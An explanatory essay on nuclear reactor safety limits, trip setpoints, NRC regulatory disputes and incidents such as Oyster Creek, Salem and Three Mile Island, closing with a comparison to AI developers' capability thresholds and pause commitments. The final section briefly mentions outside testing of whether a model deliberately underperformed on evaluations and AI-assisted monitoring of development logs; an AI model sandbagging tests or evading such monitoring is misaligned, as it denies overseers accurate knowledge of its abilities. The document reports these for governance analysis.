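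NRC staff had two further objections to using even a correctly calculated allowable value as the LSSS. According to a 2007 draft from the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), the staff's position was that many specifications required no action as long as a test found the channel on the safe side of the allowable value. Plants did restore the setting, but under procedures outside the specifications. A channel left near the allowable value might drift past it before the next test, so the staff held that the limiting trip setpoint was the LSSS.

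The other objection was that the extra margin between the nominal and limiting setpoints makes malfunctioning channels harder to notice. Suppose a channel set to 109 percent normally drifts by no more than two points, and a test finds it at 112. Something is probably wrong with it, but it passes because it is still below an allowable value of 112.5. A channel that has fallen to 104 percent passes even more easily.

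The NRC staff explained its position on August 24, 2006, in Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-17, a type of notice that gives the agency's views without imposing requirements. The staff called for a band of acceptable test results with upper and lower limits. If a test found the setpoint outside the band, the licensee had to evaluate the channel immediately, before returning it to service.

### The industry's complaint

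The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, had asked the NRC to delay the notice. It wanted public comment first and feared the notice would constrain a joint solution the task force was already drafting. In a reply a week before publication, the NRC (2006) pointed to numerous public meetings on the subject. It also said that the issues involved no safety concern requiring immediate action and that licensees did not have to respond to the notice.

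NEI sharpened its complaint in an October 2008 paper on inconsistent NRC practice. It wrote that the staff had been "adjusting its position" since about 2004, first over Method 3, then over calibration, and finally over which trips counted as LSSS. NEI had sent the NRC two technical reports defending its view, but the NRC had declined to review them. NEI also objected that the staff would not accept an application to raise the power of the Monticello plant in Minnesota without a commitment to follow the 2006 notice, which made voluntary guidance "a de facto requirement."

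The charge of inconsistency is well founded, because the staff designated the allowable value as the LSSS in 1999 but insisted on the limiting trip setpoint by 2007. But the technical objection to Method 3 is sound, because a plant that followed the method in good faith could have passed a channel that did not protect its analytical limit.

The dispute over scope is harder to settle. NEI argued that the duty to protect safety limits applies only to disturbances expected during a plant's lifetime, so it does not cover trips that act only in rarer accidents. The staff relied on the broader wording of section 50.36, which ties the LSSS to variables with significant safety functions.

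### The compromise in TSTF-493

The task force's solution, TSTF-493, added two notes to the tests of the affected trips. The 2007 draft states that the industry did not share the NRC's concern and calls the proposal a "compromise agreement". The allowable value stayed in the specifications as a limit on test results, but it was no longer the only criterion.

The first note concerns the as-found tolerance, the band a normally working channel should be in when technicians test it. If the channel is outside the band, they have to verify that it works as required before returning it to service. The second note requires them to reset the channel to within the as-left tolerance, a narrower band around the limiting or nominal setpoint, or declare it inoperable.

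For the neutron flux trip, suppose that the nominal setpoint is 109 percent, the as-found tolerance is 2.1 points either way and the allowable value is 112.5 percent. A test could then have these results:

| Setpoint found in the test | What the plant does |
|---|---|
| 106.9 to 111.1 percent | Resets the channel if necessary and returns it to service |
| Below 106.9, or above 111.1 and up to 112.5 percent | Evaluates the channel before returning it to service, and records the problem for further action |
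| Above 112.5 percent | Declares the channel inoperable immediately |
| Any value, if the channel will not reset to within the as-left tolerance | Declares the channel inoperable |

The notes do not apply to every device. A limit switch either operates or does not, and if it operates at a different point, someone has probably moved it. Purely digital logic should not drift between tests. Mechanical safety valves already have a testing programme with its own limits.

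The owners of PWRs and BWRs then disagreed about which trips the notes should cover, and work stopped in 2008. PWR owners included all the reactor trips and the signals that start emergency equipment, while BWR owners included only some of them. Meanwhile, the staff was reviewing amendments one plant at a time, which made the specifications less uniform, according to the NRC's slides for a meeting with the task force, *TSTF-493, "Clarify Application of Setpoint Methodology for LSSS Functions"* (2008). The staff proposed publishing the solution with two options.

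The NRC made the final version, Revision 4, available on May 11, 2010. Under Option A, a plant adds the notes to a standard list of trips and keeps the setpoint values in its specifications. It must submit calculations only if it changes a value, according to the NRC's *Notice of Availability of the Models for Plant-Specific Adoption* (2010). Under Option B, the plant moves the values from the specifications to a setpoint control program.

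Adoption was voluntary, and plants could ask for something narrower than either option. Duke Energy, for example, applied to the NRC to use Option A for a single function.

### How Revision 4 of the guide judges a channel

The NRC added the compromise to its general guidance in February 2021, in Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.105. Earlier revisions had endorsed ISA's 1982 and 1994 standards, and Revision 4 endorsed the 2018 edition without exceptions. The NRC explained that many older allowable values were not based on a consistent analysis of how channels behave. The as-found tolerance is now the benchmark for whether a channel works.

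Overestimating drift makes the total uncertainty larger and the trip setting safer, but it also widens the as-found tolerance, so a failing channel can look normal. ISA therefore recommends larger estimates for the total uncertainty and smaller ones for the tolerance.

Engineers have long disagreed about how to extend a manufacturer's drift figure to a longer calibration interval. A manufacturer may state that a sensor drifts by up to 0.25 percent of span in six months, while the plant calibrates it every 24 months. If the sensor keeps drifting in the same direction, it could drift by up to 1.0 percent between calibrations. If each six-month drift is independent, the square-root method gives 0.5 percent. Following ISA's advice, an engineer could use 1.0 percent to choose the trip setting and 0.5 percent to judge the test.

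ISA also changed the figure that shows how the limits relate. The previous version connected the nominal setpoint to the allowable value, which could suggest that engineers should derive one from the other, as in Method 3. The new figure places the as-found and as-left tolerances around the nominal setpoint and no longer shows how that setpoint relates to the allowable value.

One commenter still found the figure misleading because it puts the safety limit and the analytical limit on a single scale, though they usually apply to different variables. The overtemperature trip, for instance, acts on measured temperatures to protect a boiling limit that no instrument measures. The NRC answered that the figure included both limits only as reference points, since the safety analysis determines them.

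### The nonconcurrence

Revision 4 replaced an earlier draft, DG-1141, from 2014. Outsiders sent many comments on that draft, and by 2015 the staff had prepared draft replies and an updated text. The NRC then stopped the work because ISA was about to revise its standard. The next draft, DG-1363, came out in August 2020 and did little more than endorse ISA's new edition.

Under DG-1141, the test of a channel would have been how far its setpoint had moved since technicians last set it. If technicians leave a channel at 108.5 percent and later find it at 111, it has moved 2.5 points, more than a tolerance of 2.1. A test against the nominal setpoint of 109 would miss this unusual drift because the channel is only 2.0 points away.

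Paul Rebstock, an NRC engineer and the principal author of DG-1141, formally disagreed with two aspects of its replacement, according to the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*. NRC employees can file such a nonconcurrence when they cannot support a document. One commenter described Rebstock's statement as a request for a stricter requirement than 95/95, and asked the staff to either justify a stricter requirement or explain why a 5 percent uncertainty was acceptable.

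The staff changed nothing in the draft because of the nonconcurrence. It gave three reasons for keeping 95/95:

- The criterion comes from section 50.68, a rule on preventing an accidental chain reaction in stored fuel.
- Each channel has to meet the criterion separately, so several redundant channels together give reasonable assurance.
- The NRC cannot use a guide to change a regulation.

The argument about redundancy is the strongest. With two-out-of-four voting, a trip comes too late only if at least three channels are late. If each channel has a 5 percent chance of being late and the errors are independent, the chance of a late trip is about 1 in 2,000.

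That calculation does not fit the neutron flux trip well, because the trip's largest error comes from cold water around the core, which tends to affect all four detectors in the same direction. The same heat balance also calibrates all four. Redundancy helps with drift in separate racks but very little with these shared errors. For this trip, the three points of extra margin below the limiting setpoint probably protect the plant more than the additional channels do.

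The other two reasons are weaker. Section 50.68 shows that the NRC accepts 95/95 for another purpose, but a stricter guide on trip settings would not have changed that rule. The NRC did agree to release the documents Rebstock had cited, with a notice that they had "no regulatory significance."

### Moving the setpoints out of the licence

Under Option B, a licensee moves the nominal setpoints and allowable values to the final safety analysis report, or to a manual that the report incorporates. The technical specifications keep the test requirements and gain a section that establishes the setpoint control program. The program lists the trips it covers, the approved calculation method, and the limiting setpoint, nominal setpoint, allowable value and tolerances for each trip.

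The licensee can then change a setpoint under section 50.59, without a licence amendment, as long as it follows the approved method. For example, if it replaced a pressure sensor with a more accurate one, it could recalculate the setpoint and adjust the channels. It would need the NRC's approval only if it substantively altered the method or the program, or if the change did not meet section 50.59.

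The NRC examines the method closely before it approves a program. Under its staff guidance for Option B, the licensee has to show that its estimates of random errors meet 95/95 with an adequate sample, and that it has identified the errors that always push in one direction. It also has to describe how the calculation reflects the way its technicians actually test the channels. This requirement addresses an old problem in which some licensees found that the settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with their engineering calculations.

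This arrangement reduces routine amendments and lets a plant correct an unsafe setpoint sooner, without first applying to change its licence. The NRC can also review one method thoroughly instead of many separate numbers. The core operating limits report similarly lets a plant update its fuel curves for each new core.

In exchange, the NRC gives up its review of each new value before the plant uses it. Its staff can examine the calculations afterwards, in the yearly updates to the safety analysis report or during scheduled inspections, so a plant might run for months with a mistaken setpoint before anyone outside the company saw it. The public also loses the notice and the chance to request a hearing that a licence amendment would provide.

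Option B also fits awkwardly with section 50.36, which requires the technical specifications to include the LSSS. Under the staff guidance, the limiting trip setpoints of the most important trips are LSSS, but Option B removes their values from the specifications. The NRC accepts this because the specifications still require the plant to follow the approved method and perform the tests.

A licensee can sometimes also change an analytical limit under section 50.59, so at a plant with such a program both ends of the margin can move without a licence amendment. The pressure limit of 2,735 psig would stay in the licence, but the company could change both the 2,445 psig assumed in the analysis and the setting below it under its own evaluation.

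## What happens when a limit is crossed or protection fails

Section 50.36 requires a plant to shut down if it exceeds a safety limit, but the plant's technical specifications set the deadline. In the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse plants, last revised in 2021, the deadline depends on the operating mode. Mode 1 is power operation and mode 2 is startup. In mode 3, hot standby, the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot. The coolant is progressively cooler in modes 4 and 5.

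### Deadlines at each layer

| Situation in a Westinghouse plant | What the operators must do |
|---|---|
| The plant exceeds a core safety limit in mode 1 or 2 | Return within the limit and reach hot standby within 1 hour |
| Coolant pressure exceeds 2,735 psig in mode 1 or 2 | Return within the limit and reach hot standby within 1 hour |
| Coolant pressure exceeds 2,735 psig in mode 3, 4 or 5 | Return within the limit within 5 minutes |
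| One of the four channels for a trip fails | Usually, put the channel in the tripped state within 72 hours, or reach hot standby within 6 hours after that |
| Two of the four channels fail | Start shutting down within 1 hour, then reach mode 3 within 7 hours, mode 4 within 13 and mode 5 within 37 |

A trip takes only a few seconds and in most cases would already have put the reactor in hot standby, so the one-hour deadline matters mainly if the automatic protection failed. The deadline is much shorter in a plant that is already shut down, because cold steel is less ductile.

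The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires the company to telephone the NRC, later file a written Licensee Event Report, keep the records of its review for three years after that report, and wait for the agency's permission before restarting.

A failed trip channel is less urgent, because putting it in the tripped state makes the trip more sensitive than before. With two failed channels, the trip may depend on both of the remaining ones working. The standard specifications have no remedy for that case, so a general rule, LCO 3.0.3, requires the plant to shut down. The rule covers any failure for which the specifications provide no action, and any action the plant has not completed in time. If technicians repair the fault during the shutdown, the plant may halt it.

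LCO 3.0.3 allows seven hours to reach hot standby, compared with one hour for a safety limit violation. The longer time is reasonable because the barriers are still sound and a hurried shutdown has risks of its own. Those risks also led the industry to seek fewer forced shutdowns. A notice in the Federal Register (2006) proposed adding specific actions for some failures at plants designed by Combustion Engineering, so that those failures would no longer fall under LCO 3.0.3. The NRC approved a version dated November 2011.

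### Settings that drifted or acted too early

In the early 1970s, setpoints drifted past their limits at some plants that had treated the limit as a target and set their channels exactly at the value in the specifications. If such a channel is as likely to drift one way as the other, about half of the tests will find it on the wrong side of the limit, even though nothing is broken.

ISA's standard on setpoints explains that other settings were too close to the end of the instrument's range. If an instrument reads only up to 120 percent power and its trip setting drifts to 121 percent, the channel can never trip. This was more serious than a paperwork violation because it removed the protection.

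ISA began a review of the problem in April 1975 and issued its first standard in 1982. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards attributed part of the problem to companies using different calculation methods and disagreeing on what an allowable value was. The remedy was therefore a common method and vocabulary as well as more margin.

Moving every setting in the cautious direction would not solve the problem for all equipment, as an event at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant showed on September 16, 1978. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (1979), it started when the protective relays on a transformer serving both of the plant's reactors cut off the power. The relays were still set for one reactor, and both were drawing on the transformer. The backup transformer was overloaded, and its voltage dropped.

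Unit 2 then lost power to some of its instruments, partly because three of its four inverters (devices that turn battery power into alternating current) had the wrong time-delay settings. The loss of power started all the emergency systems, as designed. It also started the system that switches the cooling pumps from a water tank to the sump at the bottom of the containment. That switch should happen about 30 minutes into an accident, when the tank is nearly empty. This time it happened at once, and about 60,000 gallons drained into the sump in 90 seconds.

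Nobody was in danger, because Unit 2 had not yet started its first chain reaction, but in a real accident the emergency pumps might have lost their water. Designing equipment to act when it loses power works well for control rods but badly for a valve that must be in one position early in an accident and another later.

### Oyster Creek, 1979

On May 2, 1979, the water level above the core of the Oyster Creek BWR in New Jersey fell below a safety limit, while the instruments that start the emergency cooling showed plenty of water.

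In early BWRs of this type, feedwater enters the annulus, a ring-shaped space between the vessel wall and the shroud that surrounds the core. From there it reaches the core only through external pipe loops, each with a recirculation pump. Oyster Creek had five loops. One set of instruments measured the water level in the annulus, and another measured it inside the shroud. An alarm sounded when the water inside the shroud fell to the "triple-low" level. The NRC's *Indication of Low Water Level in the Oyster Creek Reactor* (1979) puts that level at 4 feet 8 inches above the fuel, but the agency's report to Congress gives 5 feet 6 inches.

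The reactor was at 98 percent power when a technician testing pressure switches caused a false high-pressure signal. The reactor scrammed and the recirculation pumps stopped, both as designed. One of the two transformers that bring in outside power was out of service for an inspection, which the specifications allowed. As a result, two of the three feedwater pumps lost power 13 seconds after the scram. The third stopped because of low inlet pressure, and the operators could not restart it.

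To save water, the operators closed the main steam valves. They then started an isolation condenser, which turns steam from the core back into water and returns it to the annulus. At about the same time they closed the discharge valves in two of the loops, following a standing order. The order had been obsolete since the company modified the pumps the previous year, but nobody had updated it. The operators apparently also closed the valves in two more loops to prepare for restarting the pumps. The fifth loop was already closed because its pump needed a new seal.

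Water could now return to the core only through two-inch bypass lines around the closed valves. The annulus filled while the water in the core boiled away, and the triple-low alarm sounded 172 seconds after the scram. Forrest Remick of Pennsylvania State University later wrote to the NRC that, as he understood it, the operators at first thought the alarm was false because it contradicted their other level readings. About ten minutes after the scram, workers went to check the instrument and confirmed the reading, according to the NRC's *Oyster Creek Transient Resulting in Low Core Water Level* (1979).

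The level in the core stayed below the limit for roughly half an hour, until the operators restarted a recirculation pump and the levels in the core and the annulus evened out. During that time the annulus level never fell below 9 feet 8 inches. The emergency core spray would have started at 7 feet 2 inches, so it never received a signal.

The fuel survived. The company calculated that at least 1 to 1.5 feet of water had remained above it, and radioactivity in the coolant and in the plant's exhaust gases did not increase. The safety limit served its purpose here because it was set far enough above the fuel to leave time to correct a mistake that nobody had foreseen. The automatic settings should have acted before the limit was reached, but they did not, because they relied on an unstated assumption that water in the annulus could flow freely to the core.

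### How Oyster Creek got permission to restart

It was unclear whether Oyster Creek had legally violated a safety limit. The triple-low level was a safety limit only when the reactor's mode switch was in the "shutdown" position, and the operators had moved it to "refuel". The company treated the limit as violated anyway. It called the NRC an hour and a half after the event began, but should have called within an hour.

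An inspector reached the plant at 3:30 the next morning, and a team of 11 NRC employees followed. The team found that the procedures did not give operators specific enough instructions about closing the loops, and that their training had not made clear what each level instrument measured.

The restart took 28 days to arrange. On May 30, NRC staff briefed the commissioners for less than an hour, and a transcript survives as the NRC's *Status of May 2 Event at Oyster Creek* (1979). The staff wanted to establish that the core was undamaged and that the event would not recur. A letter from the NRC on the same day authorized the plant to resume operation under section 50.36. It made two changes to the specifications a condition of restarting:

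- The triple-low level became a safety limit in every operating mode.
- A new safety limit required the suction and discharge valves in at least two recirculation loops to be fully open, except when the reactor's head was off and the vessel was flooded.

The company also agreed to apply by June 1 for a third change, under which a low level in the annulus would start the isolation condenser automatically. This change alone would not have helped on May 2, since the annulus never reached that level. It became useful because the second change kept the annulus and the core connected.

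The second change is also an unusual safety limit, because a valve's position is not a process variable. The NRC used its strictest category of limit to protect an assumption that the other limits depended on.

Shortly before the event, the NRC had ordered BWR owners to review their plants in light of the Three Mile Island accident. Oyster Creek's engineers told the Asbury Park Press that the review had not covered the loop valves because they were not officially "safety-related". Paul Check, who led an NRC team that studied the event, answered that the company had obeyed the letter of the order but "the spirit was violated."

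The NRC required similar changes at the few other American reactors with the same layout. Remick thought the lesson applied more widely. When he spoke to operators at a newer BWR, most believed the event did not apply to them, and only one knew which of the plant's instruments measured the water level in the annulus and which measured it in the core.

### A limit that plants could cross harmlessly

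In 2005, General Electric reported nearly the opposite problem, in which a faulty pressure regulator could briefly take a BWR past its low-pressure safety limit without endangering the fuel. The NRC's *Part 21 Reports* (2005), a list of defects that suppliers must report by law, includes the notice under March 29.

The original safety analysis had missed this because of how it modelled the water. When pressure falls suddenly, steam bubbles form and the water in the vessel swells. The analysis predicted that the swelling would raise the water level enough to trip the turbine and the reactor early. Better computer models showed that the water might swell less. The reactor would then not trip until the pressure had fallen far enough for a low-pressure signal to close the main steam valves.

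The fuel was safe partly because the limit, about 25 percent power at pressures below 785 psig, left a large margin. Full-scale tests at pressures up to 800 psia indicated that the core could run above 50 percent power without drying out, according to PSEG's *License Amendment Request* (2020) for its Hope Creek plant in New Jersey.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Race to Resolve the Boiling Water Reactor Safety Limit Problem* explains that, because the limit prohibited high power at low pressure, the computer analyses that set the dryout limit did not examine this event under those conditions. A plant that crossed the limit would have been operating in conditions that its safety analysis assumed it could never reach. There was good physical evidence that those conditions were safe, but it was not part of the plant's approved analysis.

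The industry first proposed to respond to the notice by changing only the bases of the specifications. The NRC rejected this, so plants had to either raise the pressure at which the steam valves close, which would stop the event earlier, or lower the pressure in the safety limit.

PSEG tested the first option on its simulator. With a higher setting, the steam valves were more likely to close after an ordinary scram, before the operators could block the signal. Closing the valves would cut the reactor off from its condenser, which normally removes its heat. PSEG concluded that the higher setting would make the plant less safe in order to prevent a harmless violation.

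PSEG therefore asked to lower the pressure in the safety limit to 585 psig. An owners' group had recommended 685 psig, but the plant's own analysis showed that pressure at Hope Creek could briefly fall below that too. PSEG supported the 585 psig value with tests of newer fuel at lower pressures. General Electric's successor company showed that the formulas for Hope Creek's older fuel also predicted how the newer fuel behaved as the pressure fell.

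The 785 psig figure marked the edge of the conditions in which a formula had been tested, and further testing moved that edge, so the limit was not moved merely because a plant might break it. The slow pace is harder to defend. The NRC approved a similar change for a Tennessee Valley Authority plant in December 2015, but Hope Creek did not apply until September 2020, more than 15 years after the notice. If the pressure regulator had failed in the meantime, the plant would have had to shut down and wait for permission to restart, even though the fuel was never at risk.

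### Salem, 1983

Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse PWR in New Jersey, was at 12 percent power early on February 25, 1983, when the water level in one steam generator fell to the trip setting. The protection system detected the low level and sent the trip signal, but neither of the two trip breakers opened. Operators shut the reactor down from the control room 25 seconds later, according to What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*. An ATWS, or "anticipated transient without scram", is an ordinary disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip.

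Investigators then found that both breakers had also failed on February 22. Nobody had noticed, probably because the operators had ordered a manual trip at almost the same moment.

The automatic signal had cut the current to a coil in each breaker, as it should, but worn and poorly lubricated parts kept the breakers closed. The manual switch worked because it also sent current to a second coil, which opened the breakers in a different way. The 25-second delay did no damage at 12 percent power, but it could have been serious at full power, since safety analyses for such plants typically allow about two seconds for this trip to release the rods.

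Salem's two breakers were redundant, but they were the same type and had received the same poor maintenance. Their faults were therefore not random, and they failed twice in three days. A better safety limit or a more cautious trip setting would not have helped. The tiny chance of a failed trip in Watts Bar's safety report covers only random component failures, so it leaves out failures like Salem's.

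The NRC responded by requiring the automatic signal to use the second coil as well. In 1984 it also adopted the rule that requires PWRs to have an independent backup such as Watts Bar's AMSAC.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At Three Mile Island Unit 2, a PWR in Pennsylvania, the core was destroyed even though the trip worked. The NRC's *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979) identifies the loss of feedwater on March 28, 1979, as the start of the accident. Pressure rose, a relief valve on the pressurizer opened, and the reactor tripped within about eight seconds.

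The relief valve should then have closed but stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

The emergency cooling pumps started automatically. But steam was forming elsewhere in the coolant system and pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the level instrument there read high. The operators, trained to avoid overfilling the system, cut the emergency flow back sharply. Decay heat then boiled away much of the remaining water, and about half of the core melted.

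At Three Mile Island, as at Oyster Creek five weeks later, the operators trusted a level reading from one part of the system while the core, in another part, was running short of water. Oyster Creek had a safety limit on the water level above the core. But under the current Westinghouse specifications, the fuel limits no longer apply after a trip, leaving only the safety limit on maximum coolant pressure. At Three Mile Island, the pressure fell. A similar loss of cooling today might therefore destroy the core of a PWR without violating a safety limit after the trip.

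Other parts of the specifications cover the period after shutdown. Limiting conditions for operation require the emergency pumps to be available. They were available at Three Mile Island, but the requirement did not stop operators from turning them down. An order to stop training new AI models would leave a similar gap if models already in use could continue to do research.

Protection can also fail because equipment was not left ready to operate. At Three Mile Island, closed valves blocked the auxiliary feedwater for the first eight minutes of the accident. On June 2, 1979, while Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1 was preparing to start up, an NRC inspector found its emergency feedwater controls set so that the system would not have started automatically. Operators had bypassed the system during a test and had not restored it, and no procedure required anyone to check. The NRC ordered the plant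 to stay in cold shutdown until it had improved its procedures, and let it return to operation on June 14. No safety limit had been exceeded, so section 50.36 did not require the shutdown and the NRC imposed it by order.

### Accidents outside the analysed set

The day after the Three Mile Island accident, the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power asked the NRC to suspend the licences of every PWR, arguing that the accident had invalidated the plants' safety evaluations (Denton, 1979, *Suspension of All Operating Licenses*).

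Specialists in probabilistic risk assessment had been making a more careful version of this argument for several years. For each event it covers, the safety analysis generally assumes that one additional component fails and the other safety equipment works. The Reactor Safety Study, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led and the NRC published in 1975, instead estimated the probabilities of long chains of failures. It found that much of the risk came from small leaks and ordinary disturbances followed by several equipment failures or human errors, and much less came from the large pipe breaks that dominated the safety analysis.

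The Three Mile Island accident required a loss of feedwater, a stuck valve and a wrong decision by the operators, a combination that no accident analysis at the time had covered. The NRC's *Loss of Feedwater Transient at Oyster Creek* lists the 1979 event at that plant as an accident precursor, meaning an event that completed part of a possible path to core damage.

Three Mile Island, Oyster Creek and Salem all started with disturbances that the safety analysis covered, and went beyond that analysis when something failed afterwards. At Fukushima, the tsunami was higher than the plant's design allowed for. These cases only partly support the stronger claim, sometimes made by risk analysts, that the worst accidents start outside the analysed set. Analysing more starting events would have helped at Fukushima, but it would not have prevented the other three, which needed attention to what happens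 after a familiar event begins.

In the risk estimates for the Surry and Sequoyah plants, trip failures made up only a small share of the core damage risk, so more precise trip settings could do little to reduce the remaining risk. But that share is small only because the protection system rarely fails.

Probabilistic assessment has a similar weakness, because analysts can assign probabilities only to chains of failures that they have thought of. Salem's breakers also show that an estimate that assumes independent failures can be far off in a badly maintained plant. A fixed limit is less sensitive to such errors, because operators must respond to it whether or not anyone predicted the cause. At Oyster Creek, the triple-low alarm sounded for a reason that no analysis had included.

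The NRC has since added risk estimates while keeping the layered limits. The standard specifications now include an optional programme that uses risk calculations to extend some repair deadlines, such as the seven days allowed for repairing one failed subsystem. The plant must recalculate the deadline when its condition changes, and within 12 hours if the change was unplanned. The deadline cannot exceed 30 days, however low the calculated risk.

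## Thresholds in current AI safety rules

A regulator has to approve a reactor's safety limits because they are part of its licence, whereas AI developers mostly write their own limits. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company's rules call for new safeguards or a halt. The frameworks are voluntary, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, they served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

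All three frameworks have a threshold for AI that speeds up or automates AI research, the ability that could start an intelligence explosion.

### Anthropic: double the rate of progress

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Its threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times their cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

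- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the faster of two rates: the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
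- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. This is a higher bar than doubling researchers' output, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

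Anthropic revised the definition in July to settle a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI tools made progress much faster than people could manage alone but other inputs slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might continue. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to mark the start of a runaway process, but it means a shortage of computing power could hide a large contribution from AI, and progress would suddenly accelerate once the shortage ended. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

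The policy does not name the tests that decide whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. Instead, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out its evidence and reasoning. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any it has already analysed. The policy sets no warning level below the threshold. Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible but has not added any.

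Reaching the threshold does not in itself require a halt. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour systematically, and submit its Risk Reports to outside review. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all participants in its public reward programmes combined. It completed a version of that goal, limited to safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, on October 6, 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

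Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

- If it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
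- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

In other situations the company would "strongly consider" a pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether development goes ahead. If their case for continuing rests largely on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the Risk Report.

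### The margin that Anthropic dropped

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, was closer to a reactor's technical specifications. As GovAI describes it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic was also to test models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or every three months, and to keep a sixfold margin between a model that passed and the dangerous level. Because the margin was larger than the fourfold testing interval, the next test should have come before a model reached the dangerous level.

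Anthropic removed the buffer in October 2024 and lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also reports on its policy page that, in the first year, the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, because the available techniques could not predict it with confidence. The latest round of tests finished three days late, which Anthropic attributed to work that improved their quality.

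Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on February 24, 2026. Its main argument was that overall risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it makes Anthropic's limit depend on what its competitors do, which Anthropic often cannot know.

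Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It redefined the threshold in February and clarified or revised it in April and July. Moving a limit as one approaches it can be reasonable. The Hope Creek reactor's owner, for example, asked to lower a pressure limit after new fuel tests showed that the wider range was safe. Anthropic's changes, though, came from arguments about what the threshold was supposed to mean rather than from new evidence about where the danger starts.

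### OpenAI: High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. A model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement if its effect, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The Critical level is fully automated AI research, shown by either of two signs. The leading sign is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent. The lagging sign is a full generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that speed instead of about 20.

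Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework did not specify the safeguards for Critical models, and called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them.

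OpenAI usually runs its tests before a significant release rather than on fixed dates. Some tests have indicator thresholds, which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. A model that scores above one gets a closer examination. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee can overrule it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes an allowance for competition, and it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

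The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes this arrangement because OpenAI certifies its own results. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organizations helped test its biological and cybersecurity abilities and whether it deliberately underperformed on tests, but none tested self-improvement. The essay adds that current models are already superhuman at some narrow research tasks, and that the framework gives no criterion for distinguishing them from a superhuman research scientist. Both criticisms are sound. The lagging sign is easier to check than the leading one, but by the time it has lasted several months, several generations of much stronger models would exist.

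### Google DeepMind and the EU code

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has two critical capability levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development so much that progress is substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

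DeepMind has the clearest early warning among the three companies. It sets alert thresholds in its evaluations to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests, but its framework does not specify how far below the critical level to set them. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a revised one might do so within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

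When a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind strengthens the model's protection against theft and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For advanced research abilities, the company also reviews a safety case before large-scale use of the model inside Google. The internal review matters because a model can speed up AI research without being released.

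The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Each company that signs must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

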